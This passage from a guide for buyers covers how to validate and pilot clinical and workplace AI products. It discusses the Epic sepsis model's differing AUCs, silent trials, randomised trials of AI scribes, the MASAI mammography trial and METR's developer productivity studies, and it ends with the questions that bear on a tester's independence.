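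Michigan researchers later measured how much this matters, using the model's scores for 77,000 adults. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) gives three results, which differ only in the predictions that the researchers counted:

- 0.87 with predictions from the whole hospital stay;
- 0.62 with predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis;
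- 0.53 with predictions made before anyone ordered a blood culture.

All three AUCs are correct for one model at one hospital. A vendor could truthfully quote the first, but the last is the relevant one for a hospital that wants an early warning, and it is close to what guessing would score.

### Epic's reply and the later tests

Epic disputed the 2021 study, saying that the Michigan researchers had set a low alert threshold. The company also said that a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina had linked the model to a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients.

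The point about the threshold is true but does not help Epic much. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms, but the model would have caught less than the 33% of cases it did catch, and the AUC of 0.63 does not depend on the threshold. The Prisma Health result is about deaths, so it doesn't contradict the Michigan figures on accuracy. Finding out whether the model reduced deaths would take a trial with a proper comparison group.

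Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, and that the two sides had defined sepsis and its timing differently. That is fair, but the definitions are not equally good for a hospital, which is buying the model to learn about sepsis before its doctors do. An analysis using Epic's definition could not test whether the model does this.

Other hospitals also got disappointing results from the original model. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) tested it in two county emergency departments. It caught 14.7% of sepsis cases, and 7.6% of its alerts were correct.

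Epic released a revised model in 2022 that trains on each hospital's own past records. Epic also switched to the international consensus definition of sepsis, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the revised model on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.83 to 0.86 in Epic's own tests, so this time outsiders broadly confirmed the vendor's claim. The revised model beat the original at every site. When the researchers counted only predictions made before doctors had shown any suspicion of sepsis, the AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90.

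As the researchers applied it, the consensus definition of sepsis requires that somebody ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. The test therefore leaves out cases that every doctor missed, which are the ones where a warning would help most.

More than 100 health organisations were still using the original model in August 2025, so the older results are still relevant to them.

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined outside tests of several of Epic's models.

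| What the model predicts | AUC reported by Epic | Average AUC in outside tests |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden deterioration in hospital | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Need for end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Sepsis (original model) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

The test results for deterioration matched Epic's figure almost exactly, and those for readmission came close. The drop for end-of-life care is partly due to which patients were tested. Two of the three studies covered only cancer patients and found AUCs of 0.71 and 0.73, while the third covered 215,731 older adults and found 0.82.

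Epic told TechTarget that the review mostly covered its first-generation models, and that Epic too advises customers to validate models locally (*Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*). The objection about first-generation models is correct for sepsis, since all the sepsis studies in the review tested the original model.

### How to run a local validation

Most of the problems with the sepsis figures involved definitions and timing, which a hospital can settle before it looks at any results. A hospital testing a sepsis model could proceed as follows.

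1. Take the records of every eligible patient over a recent period, including those whom the emergency department sent home. The vendor must not have used the same records to train or adjust the model. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, cite a rule of thumb of at least 100 to 200 cases in the rarer group. If 3% of patients get sepsis, that means about 3,300 to 6,700 patients.

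2. Write down what counts as a case and when it begins, before anyone runs the model. Clinicians then read a random sample of records to check that the definition picks out the right patients. The hospital also needs the time of the first order that shows suspicion, such as a blood culture, so that it can count the predictions made before then.

3. Run the version on offer, with its settings frozen, and give it only what the record contained at each moment. A blood result enters the record when the laboratory releases it, not when a nurse draws the sample, and billing codes arrive after the patient has gone home. This step is easy to get wrong, because hospital databases often store the final, corrected version of a record.

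4. Compare the alerts with what happened, at the threshold that the hospital would use. The main results are the sensitivity, the share of alerts that were right, and how long before the doctors each correct alert came. If the hospital used these records to choose the threshold, it needs to check that threshold on a later batch.

5. Repeat the comparison for each patient group and department, and state how many cases each result rests on.

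The definition in step 2 can change the result a great deal. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested the revised Epic model against three standard definitions at Mass General Brigham, a Boston health system. On the same patients, the AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on the definition. A vendor free to choose the definition after seeing the results could report the highest figure.

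In step 4, the hospital has to decide whether to count patients or predictions. When Wong, Currey and colleagues counted each stay at Michigan once, 13% of the patients the revised model flagged later developed sepsis. When they counted every score above the threshold, sepsis followed within 12 hours after only 3% of them. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a 2026 evaluation at Tufts, found a similar gap, with an AUC of 0.86 per patient and 0.62 per prediction. The per-patient figure suits a hospital that would put flagged patients on a watch list. The per-prediction figure is closer to what nurses will experience if they get an alert for every high score.

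The breakdown in step 5 can be reassuring. In Boston, the AUC was 0.92 for Black patients, 0.91 for Asian patients and 0.88 for white patients. The AUC for predicting sepsis within the next eight hours varied more by department, at 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Dutta and colleagues suggest that intensive care patients are hard to rank by risk because they are all so ill.

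### Why hospitals get different results

The four health systems that tested the revised model used the same definition of sepsis and the same analysis, but their results still differed.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Patients with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
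| Threshold score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

Case mix, meaning the kinds of patients a hospital treats, probably explains much of the difference in AUC. Michigan and Oregon supplied data from large specialist hospitals, where patients are sicker and more of them develop sepsis after days on a ward. Sepsis is harder to recognise in a patient who already has several other illnesses. The original model had shown the same pattern. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, its AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals and was lower at those where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several conditions at once.

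Case mix also depends on which patients the testers include. Dutta and colleagues found an AUC of 0.89 across all patients in Boston, but 0.75 among those admitted to hospital from the emergency department. Two thirds of the full group had gone home after treatment in the emergency department, and hardly any of them had sepsis. A model can easily rank them below the sick patients, so including them raises the AUC. A hospital that wants alerts on its wards should expect an AUC nearer 0.75.

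Prevalence separately affects the share of alerts that are correct. The model ranked patients by sepsis risk better at MetroHealth than in Oregon, but a smaller share of its MetroHealth alerts were correct because sepsis was less than a third as common there.

Recording habits matter because a model can use only the data staff have already entered. Epic advises against relying on the revised model during a patient's first hour if there is no blood count yet, so Wong, Currey and colleagues left out patients who developed sepsis in that time. At Michigan this removed 30% of the sepsis cases. The 60% sensitivity applies only to the remaining 70%, so the model gave a usable warning in about 42% of all cases there. A hospital with a faster laboratory would exclude fewer cases.

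Models can also learn patterns specific to a hospital instead of signs of disease. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model that detected hip fractures on X-rays with an AUC of 0.78. The AUC fell to 0.52 when researchers compared patients who were similar in age, pain and other characteristics, and whose scans were similar in urgency and scanner model. The model had apparently relied on information such as which machine took the X-ray, which would be of little use in a hospital with different machines.

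A threshold that works in one hospital can fail in another. At Emory, a threshold of 37 caught 60% of cases. Michigan would have had to set its threshold at 14 to catch the same share, so it would have missed many more patients if it had copied Emory's setting.

For these reasons, Van Calster and colleagues call a single outside study a snapshot. A buyer who had read only the 2021 Michigan paper would have expected an AUC of 0.63 from the original model, but two of the nine hospitals in the later study got 0.72. Favourable results are no more reliable as a guide to other hospitals. Even a model that has done well in dozens of places may perform worse than expected in the next one, although a hospital would have much better grounds for trying it.

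A hospital's own result also goes out of date. In 2001, EuroSCORE, a model that predicts deaths after heart surgery, predicted a death rate of 5.6% in Britain and Ireland, but 4.1% of patients died. Ten years later it predicted 7.6%, and 2.8% died. Its AUC did not get worse, because it still ranked patients about as well as before. A hospital that repeated only the AUC calculation would have missed the problem, so each new check should also compare predicted risks with actual outcomes. It makes sense to repeat the validation at fixed intervals and after any change to the model, the laboratory or the way staff keep records.

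### What a silent trial adds

Past records are tidier than live data, as a team at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children found. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes the team's model, which used ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys to predict which children would need surgery. On past images that the team had set aside, the AUC was 0.90. The researchers then ran the model on new patients for about five months without showing clinicians its predictions. The AUC fell to 0.50, and the model flagged every kidney.

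The team first suspected the patients, who were younger than before and had more trouble on the right side. Adjusting for age and side hardly helped. The main cause was that the old images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. Saving the new images as JPEGs raised the AUC to 0.85, and after retraining it reached 0.91 in a second silent trial. No test on the old images could have revealed this fault, and in live use the system would have pointed every child towards surgery.

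The study by Dutta and colleagues was also a silent trial, but much larger. They matched the revised Epic model's inputs to the names and codes in their own records, then trained the model on about 250,000 encounters from 2023. From March to August 2024, it scored every adult in nine hospitals every 15 minutes, and the software stored the scores where clinicians could not see them. Nobody changed the model during that time. If a record did not mention oxygen, the system treated the patient as breathing room air. It left other gaps as they were, so the results reflect the model's performance with the usual missing data.

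The trial gave the hospitals a realistic estimate of the workload. At the threshold that best balanced the two kinds of error, the model caught 82% of sepsis cases, typically 3.4 hours before the patient met the definition. But it also flagged 21% of all patients, and only 11% of those it flagged developed sepsis. Across the nine hospitals, that would have been about 250 flagged patients a day, of whom roughly 29 would develop sepsis. A manager can compare the number of flagged patients with the number of nurses available to check them. Even at thresholds that few patients reached, no more than half of the alerts were correct.

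Hiding the output also keeps the alerts from affecting which patients are counted as sepsis cases. If doctors see an alert, some will order a culture and antibiotics to be safe, and the consensus definition may then count the patient as a sepsis case, making the alert appear correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge this risk, because their four health systems were already using the revised model's alerts during the test. Sepsis rates did not rise after the change, so the effect was probably small. They would have preferred to test both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care. A silent trial is therefore much easier to run before a system goes live than afterwards.

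Silent trials are becoming more common, but their quality varies. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) found 75 published between 2015 and 2025 and no formal guidelines for running them. Nearly all reported measures such as AUC, but far fewer described checking the system's output against what clinicians found in the patients. *Artificial Intelligence, in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) describes an international group that is writing guidance and wants silent trials to cover workflow and fairness as well as accuracy, and to help hospitals choose thresholds.

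### Records, bidders and small hospitals

The Norwegian Directorate of Health's *Rating the offered AI systems* (2025) suggests that health services use their own data to test bidders' products before buying, to check that the data flows correctly and to measure performance. It also points out several obstacles.

Hospitals collected their records to treat patients, so they need a legal basis for using them to test a product. This is usually easier to establish if the records stay at the hospital. The four health systems that tested the revised Epic model each analysed their own patients' records and shared only the results. Their ethics boards did not require patients' consent because the risk was minimal. Approval can also be easier if the system's output is hidden during the test. When English hospitals ran a chest X-ray system this way, local managers could approve it as a service evaluation,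 according to *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* (2026).

Public buyers also have to treat bidders equally. The Norwegian directorate warns that if a hospital has already tested one company's product in full, the other bidders may need the same information and a similar chance to show what they can do, which can take a long time. It is simpler to test all the products during the tender, on the same records and with the same technical help. If one bidder is allowed to train its model on the hospital's data, the others should get the same chance.

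If a vendor refuses to allow a test before the contract is signed, the directorate suggests a clause that lets the buyer end the contract if the system does not perform as expected on the buyer's own data. For a sepsis model, the clause could require the system to catch at least 60% of cases before the first antibiotic order while flagging no more than 10% of patients (both limits are invented for illustration).

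Small hospitals face a harder problem because they have few analysts and few cases. The two small rural hospitals in the Boston trial had a combined 102 sepsis cases in five and a half months under the consensus definition, which barely met the recommended minimum. Under another, stricter definition they had only 19, and at that rate they would need almost two and a half years to collect 100.

Free software can reduce the work of validating a model locally. The Norwegian Directorate of Health's *Relevant sources for phase 5* points to an open-source tool from Epic for this purpose. A hospital that uses a vendor's tool still has to choose the definition of sepsis and the cut-off time itself, since those choices caused most of the problems with the original model. *Initiated*, the directorate's plan for further work, lists support for general practitioners and municipal health services and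 advice on validating new versions of products already in use as unmet needs.

Neighbouring hospitals can share an analyst and agree on one protocol, as long as they report each site's results separately. Even a hospital that must rely on others for accuracy figures can measure how often the system raises an alarm on its own patients, because this doesn't require knowing who had sepsis. If the system flags 100 of 500 patients in a silent run, the hospital can expect it to flag roughly 17% to 24% of similar patients, and can decide whether it has the staff to respond.

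## How can a pilot show whether the system helps?

Nobody acts on the system's output in a silent trial, so the trial can show how often the system is right but not whether it leaves patients or staff better off. Finding that out requires a pilot, which is limited real use of the system before a decision to buy or expand it.

Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a system helps. A sepsis alert that is always right changes nothing if doctors have already ordered antibiotics when it arrives, while a system that makes errors may still be useful. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* describes a 16-week trial of an AI scribe at a hospital service on Australia's Gold Coast. Of the staff who answered a survey, 47% had found invented content in the scribe's notes, but 84% said it made them more efficient. It is unclear whether it did, because only 43 of the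 100 clinicians answered and the median participant used the scribe in two consultations a week, which is too few to save much time.

### Six ways to make the comparison

To find out whether a system helps, a buyer has to estimate what would have happened without it, and the main pilot designs differ in how they do this.

| Design | How it works | What it rules out | What can still mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
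| Before-and-after | Measure the same staff before and after they get the system | Differences between people | Anything else that changed in the meantime |
| Comparison with non-users | Compare the change among users with the change among colleagues | Changes that affect everyone | Users chose the system and may differ from the rest |
| Randomisation by person | A lottery decides who gets the system | Differences between keen and reluctant staff | Colleagues influence each other |
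| Randomisation by ward or team | A lottery decides which wards get it | Most influence between colleagues | With few wards, luck matters more |
| Staggered introduction in random order | Everyone gets it, and a lottery decides when | Keen staff starting first | Other changes over time, unless the analysis allows for them |
| Crossover between two vendors | Each person uses both products, in random order | Differences between people | Habits learned on the first product |

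A before-and-after comparison is the cheapest design and the easiest to misread. Clinicians may volunteer to try an AI scribe when their paperwork is at its worst, and some would feel better a month later without it. Measuring non-users as well helps account for changes that affect everybody, such as a quiet season. Researchers subtract the change among non-users from the change among users, a method called difference-in-differences. The result will still be wrong if users would have improved faster than non-users even without the system.

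Assigning the system by lottery puts equally keen people in both groups, on average. Assigning it to individuals usually gives the most precise answer for a given number of staff. This works less well for a sepsis alert, because nurses who get alerts about some patients may start to watch all their patients more closely. Assigning whole wards avoids this but gives a less precise answer, because nurses on the same ward tend to be similar.

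A staggered introduction suits a buyer that has promised the system to everyone, and it lets the buyer train one batch of staff at a time. The people still waiting serve as the comparison group, so the comparison ends when the last batch starts.

In a crossover trial, each clinician uses both products in turn. If clinicians' scores with the two products have a correlation of 0.65, this design needs about a sixth as many clinicians as a trial that gives each product to a separate group and measures everyone once. But the buyer learns only which product is better, not whether either is better than no scribe, unless the buyer adds a period without one.

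### AI scribes in real clinics

Olson, Meeker and colleagues (2025), in *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, surveyed clinicians at six US health systems before they got Abridge's scribe and again after 30 days. The share with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8%. Clinicians also reported spending 0.9 fewer hours a week (10.8 minutes per workday) on notes outside clinic hours.

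Of the 451 participants, 272 completed both surveys. If burnout did not change among the others, the average fall across all 451 would be about 8 percentage points instead of 13. The surveys were not anonymous, Abridge sent them for five of the six health systems, and the second survey introduced its questions with the words "With Abridge". Olson and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have wanted to please their managers, and that the study had no control group to account for other changes.

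Other pilots had much lower response rates. At Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, 11% of 557 users answered the follow-up survey, according to Harvard Gazette's *Physicians embrace AI note-taking technology* (2025). *Ambient Documentation Technology in Clinician Experience of Documentation Burden and Burnout* reports that the share of Emory clinicians who thought their documentation routine was good for their well-being rose from 1.6% to 32.3%. If 62 people answered, those percentages match a rise from 1 person to 20.

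People also misjudge how much time they save. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* describes a pilot in which most clinicians reported saving hours a week outside clinic, but the record system's logs showed that even frequent users saved only 13.6 minutes a day on notes.

Comparing users with non-users can considerably shrink a pilot's estimate of the benefit. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes Using Ambient Listening* includes a study of 3,442 physicians in which time on notes fell from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes per visit for users and from 5.0 to 4.7 minutes for non-users. Users' time fell by 30 seconds per visit, but that was only 12 seconds more than the drop among non-users.

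At five US academic centres, Rotenstein and colleagues compared 1,809 clinicians who adopted an AI scribe with about 6,770 who did not. Adopters saved 16.0 minutes of documentation per eight scheduled hours, according to *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*.

Neither study can fully separate the effect of the scribe from the effect of who chose to use it. The problem is worse when doctors choose visit by visit, as they did in the emergency department that *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* examined. Documentation took 28% less time in visits with the scribe. But Wolfe and Welsh (2026), in *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, point out that emergency doctors mostly use scribes for less urgent patients who need no interpreter, and those patients' notes are probably quicker to write even without a scribe.

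Two randomised trials published since late 2025 avoid this problem. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025) assigned 238 physicians at the University of California, Los Angeles, to use Microsoft's DAX Copilot, a rival called Nabla, or their usual methods for two months. Nabla cut time spent on notes by 9.5% compared with the usual methods (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 17.2%). The estimated cut for DAX was 1.7%, with an interval from a 9.4% cut to a 5.9% increase.

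The DAX result shows how much a pilot's design can matter. In an earlier before-and-after pilot, 46 clinicians spent 20.4% less time in notes after they started using DAX, according to Wolfe and Welsh. A buyer who had seen only that figure would have expected a much larger saving than UCLA got, though the design may not explain the whole gap because the hospitals and software versions also differed.

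Low use also held down the UCLA results. Physicians used Nabla in only 29.5% of their visits, but Lukac and colleagues calculated the 9.5% saving across all visits. If the whole saving came from the visits with Nabla, and these were otherwise typical, it was about 32% per visit. The 9.5% figure is the better guide to what a health system would save by just handing out licences, though it might save closer to 32% if it also persuaded physicians to use the tool.

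*A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) describes a 24-week trial of Abridge at the University of Wisconsin. A lottery determined whether each of the 66 clinicians got access in week 1, 7 or 13. The university's health system bought the licences, and Abridge provided no funding. Participants completed 99.7% of the surveys. Burnout fell by 0.44 points on a 1-to-5 scale (interval 0.25 to 0.62), according to *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation*. Time spent on notes fell by about 20 minutes a day.

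| Design | Study | Time saved | Burnout or exhaustion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before-and-after | Olson and colleagues, Abridge | 10.8 minutes per workday outside clinic hours, self-reported | Share with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% |
| Comparison with non-users | Rotenstein and colleagues, AI scribes at five centres | 16.0 minutes per eight scheduled hours | – |
| Randomised by person | Lukac and colleagues, Nabla | 9.5% of time in notes | Down 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 4; interval just includes no change |
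| Randomised by person | Lukac and colleagues, DAX | 1.7% of time in notes; interval includes no change | Down 0.32 on the same scale |
| Staggered, random order | Afshar and Baumann, Abridge | About 20 minutes a day in notes | Down 0.44 on a scale from 1 to 5 |

AI scribes probably save some time on notes, though far less than the 69.1% that *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* reported in a test with simulated visits. The evidence on evening work is weaker. Neither product at UCLA changed it significantly. In Wisconsin, the first analysis showed a saving of about 30 minutes a day, but after Afshar and Baumann excluded the most extreme 3% of observations, the saving fell to 11 minutes and was no longer significant. The 11-minute figure matches what Olson's participants reported, so their estimate may have been right, but the trial does not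 confirm it.

The randomised trials gave more support to the burnout result. As a share of each scale's range, the average improvement was about 5% in the six-system survey, 6% and 8% at UCLA, and 11% in Wisconsin. The comparison is rough because the questionnaires differ, but the measured improvement was no smaller in the randomised trials than in the uncontrolled survey.

All these burnout figures come from people who knew whether they had a scribe, so even with a lottery, some could have felt better just because they got something they wanted. That might explain why DAX users felt less exhausted without clearly saving time. Scribes may also make work less tiring in ways other than saving time. Rebecca Mishuris, one of the researchers on the five-centre study, thinks the time savings are too modest to fully explain the changes in burnout, according to Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes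 linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time*. A buyer could also track staff turnover, which does not depend on how people answer a survey.

### A screening trial that upheld an AI product

Sweden's MASAI trial tested AI support for breast cancer screening on a much larger scale. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to that routine or to screening supported by ScreenPoint Medical's Transpara software. The software marked suspicious areas for the radiologists and gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

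Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that AI support reduced the reading work by 44% and led to the detection of 29% more cancers. Neither figure shows whether women benefited, because less reading could mean more missed tumours, and some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm. The trial's main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers, the often aggressive cancers that doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next round.

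Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) reported the trial's final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. There were 82 interval cancers with AI support (1.55 per 1,000 women) and 93 without (1.76 per 1,000). The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The software passed because the upper end of that range was just below the researchers' limit of 1.20, or 20% more interval cancers than under the normal routine. With half as many women and the same rates, the confidence interval would have reached about 1.34 and the trial would have been inconclusive.

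ScreenPoint has promoted the result as a 12% reduction in interval cancers, according to Femtech Insider's *ScreenPoint Medical's Breast AI reduced interval cancers by 12% in landmark trial*. The confidence interval also includes an 18% increase, so the trial supports the claim that AI-assisted screening is not much worse on this outcome, but not that it is better. Not being much worse is enough for a routine that needs 44% less reading. The software's advantage was clearer in sensitivity, which was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so the extra detection did not bring more false alarms.

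Public and charitable funds paid for the trial. Its results apply to radiologists working with the software, because at least one person read every mammogram. The trial did not test letting the software dismiss low-risk scans by itself.

### Coding tools that felt faster than they were

Firms that buy AI for their programmers have the same problem judging how much time it saves. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, ran in early 2025. METR asked 16 experienced developers to list real tasks in software projects they knew well, then chose at random, for each of 246 tasks, whether the developer could use AI.

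The developers expected AI to shorten the tasks by 24%, and afterwards believed it had shortened them by 20%. It actually made them 19% longer, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. At that rate, a task that takes 100 minutes without AI would take 119 minutes with it, while the developers would have guessed 80.

Defining the tasks before the lottery was important because the measures used in other studies, such as lines of code or batches of changes, can rise without more work getting done, for instance if AI writes longer code or developers split one change into several.

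The 19% slowdown is out of date. The developers mainly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are now several generations old. METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025. METR (2026) reported that tasks took 18% less time with AI for ten developers from the first trial (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for 47 new developers (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no change.

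METR does not trust these newer estimates and thinks the real gains were probably larger. Some developers refused to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Others worked on something else while an AI agent ran, which made their hours hard to record. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged more people from joining.

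Assigning each developer to use AI for all tasks or none would stop people from holding back particular tasks, but it would also drive away more AI enthusiasts and make the estimate less precise. A firm is in a stronger position than METR was if it runs its trial before its staff depend on the tool and draws tasks from its normal queue of work.

Without a trial, estimates of how much AI helps depend heavily on what people are asked. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) found a median reported speed-up of 3 times, but a median reported increase of only 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work, depending on the wording. Speed and value differ partly because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as building a dashboard that is quick to make but not very important. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value.

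Logs have a similar limitation. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) estimated a time savings factor of about 1.5 to 13 for seven METR staff on tasks they did with a coding agent. The researcher who did the analysis believes the true productivity gain was substantially lower.

### How pilots mislead

Volunteers are usually keener than the staff who will get the system later. According to *Evaluation of an Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation Platform for Clinicians*, Sutter Health, a Californian health system, chose the 100 clinicians for its Abridge pilot, including clinical leaders and medical software enthusiasts. Randomised trials share this weakness. UCLA's trial, described in *A Randomized-Clinical Trial of Two Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, recruited through department emails and referrals from managers,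 and Wisconsin's required participants to be willing to use the scribe. Randomising volunteers gives a fair estimate of the effect on volunteers only. If volunteers save 16 minutes a day but half of all staff would never open the software, the average saving across the organisation is 8 minutes.

Pilots also tend to get unusually good support. On the Gold Coast, a dedicated project team gave clinicians group training and help on demand, and the hospital supplied extra speakers and microphones. That is a sensible way to introduce a scribe, but a buyer who plans to offer less support after the purchase should expect a smaller benefit. If the vendor provides the help, the buyer needs to know how many hours it took and what those hours would cost later.

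A pilot that tracks many outcomes will probably find an apparent improvement in at least one. If the system does nothing and the pilot tracks ten independent outcomes, there is a 40% chance that at least one will show a statistically significant change at the usual 5% level. The Wisconsin team guarded against this by naming two main outcomes in advance, burnout and professional fulfilment, and splitting the 5% between them. Fulfilment rose with a P value of 0.04, which would normally count as significant, but the team did not claim an effect because its threshold for each outcome was 0.025.

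The six-system survey also had a registered analysis plan, but the plan is dated December 2024, after data collection had ended in October. It therefore gives weaker protection than a plan written before the first survey. Other pilots never measure the most important outcome. For example, New York tried Evolv's scanners in the subway without finding out how many weapons they missed.

Many pilots also lack a point at which the buyer must decide whether to continue. Staff get used to the software, the licences renew, and stopping begins to feel like taking something away. When Wisconsin's researchers interviewed ten participants after the trial, nearly all said they would be disappointed or would consider leaving if the software were removed. This may be good evidence that they valued it, but it also means that a buyer who sets the pass mark only after the pilot will find it hard to reject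 the software.

### A one-page pilot plan

The plan below is for a medical group with 120 clinicians that is considering an AI scribe. The limits are invented for illustration.

| Item | Plan |
|---|---|
| Question | Does the scribe save our clinicians enough time to justify its price, without putting serious errors in the record? |
| Comparator | A lottery gives 60 clinicians the scribe now. The other 60 keep their current methods, including any human scribes, until the pilot ends. |
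| Main outcome | Minutes of documentation per eight scheduled hours, including evenings, taken from the record system's logs. Everyone counts in their assigned group, even if they never open the scribe. |
| Length | 12 weeks. The first four are for learning, and only weeks 5 to 12 count. |
| Pass mark | The whole 95% confidence interval lies above 5 minutes saved, the point at which the time covers the licence fee. Reviewers also find no more than 12 serious errors in 970 randomly chosen signed notes. |
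| Failure log | Each user checks ten random drafts in weeks 2, 6 and 10, and records the type and severity of any error. IT staff log crashes, updates and hours of vendor support. |
| Decision | A named manager applies the pass mark within two weeks of the end. |
| Contract terms for leaving | The licences end on a fixed date unless the buyer signs a new order. Leaving costs nothing. The vendor returns the buyer's data and deletes its own copies, including recordings. |

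Suppose the change in documentation time varies between clinicians with a standard deviation of 20 minutes. If the scribe really saves 16 minutes, as in the five-centre comparison, it has about an 85% chance of meeting the time limit. With only 15 clinicians in each group, that chance would fall to about a third, and the buyer would probably reject a useful product. A scribe that saves exactly 5 minutes would pass only about 2.5% of the time with either number of clinicians.

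Clinicians who already have human scribes may lose time by switching to AI scribes. In one emergency department, doctors spent 4.3 minutes on each adult patient's notes with an AI scribe and 1.8 minutes with a human one, according to Wolfe and Welsh. A hospital that employs human scribes might still prefer the software because it costs less. Wisconsin's health system cut the number of clinicians with remote human scribes from 250 to 35 and saved $4.4 million. Such a buyer should compare total costs and could limit how much extra time doctors may spend on notes.

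The failure log is modeled on a pilot at the University of California, Davis. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, 2026), physicians checked drafts for wrongly included details, omissions, inventions and bias. They rated each error from 0 to 5 by the harm it could do if nobody corrected it. The form took a median of 38 seconds to complete, so the 1,800 checks in the plan above would take about 19 hours, not counting the time to read the notes.

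At Davis, 19 of 356 drafts (5.3%) contained an error that could have caused serious harm. If those drafts were typical, about 400 of the pilot's 7,545 notes had such an error. The physicians checked drafts for their own patients, and most checked fewer than the 20 requested, so the plan also has reviewers read signed notes.

A pilot depends on certain contract terms. Davis wanted to know how much of each draft its physicians had changed, but because of technical problems the vendor could supply this for only 960 notes. The contract should require the vendor to provide such data for every note, at least weekly, so that gaps show up early. It should also require notice of updates. Afshar and Baumann warn that a vendor can change a scribe at any time, so the version in week 15 may differ from the one in week 2. They checked for sudden shifts in the data every two weeks, and the team has published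 its procedures in *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* (2025). The contract should also let the buyer extend the pilot at no charge if a major update arrives halfway through.

The pilot contract should also set the price of a full rollout. If the 60 clinicians do not want to give up the software after 12 weeks, the vendor will know, and a buyer who has not yet agreed a price will have less bargaining power.

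## Who should do the testing, and who should pay for it?

A medical group with 120 clinicians can run its own pilot, but few buyers can run every test themselves. Many rely on an outside tester, often one the vendor has chosen and paid. A tester may be independent of the vendor in some ways but not others, so a buyer has to ask about each kind of independence separately.

### The parts of independence

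| Question | What can go wrong | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the tester? | The vendor hires the most lenient one | The buyer, a regulator or a lottery chooses |
| Who pays? | The tester goes easy on the vendor to get more work | A fixed fee, from the buyer or a common fund |
| Who supplies the cases and the pass mark? | The vendor picks cases that suit its product | The tester uses cases that the vendor has never seen |
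| Who can edit or block the report? | Bad results disappear | The tester can publish without the vendor's consent, and the vendor can add a reply |
| Who sees the raw results? | Nobody outside can check the averages | The buyer gets the result for every case |

Tests can fall short on any of these points. Evolv's staff edited the report on its weapons scanner, and contract terms kept researchers at the Veterans Health Administration from reporting results by product.

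Who controls the report probably matters more than who pays for the testing. If a vendor pays a fixed fee in advance to a laboratory that the buyer picked, and the laboratory may publish whatever it finds, the vendor has little influence. A tester who works for free but needs the vendor's approval to publish is less independent.

### Repeating a test or running a new one

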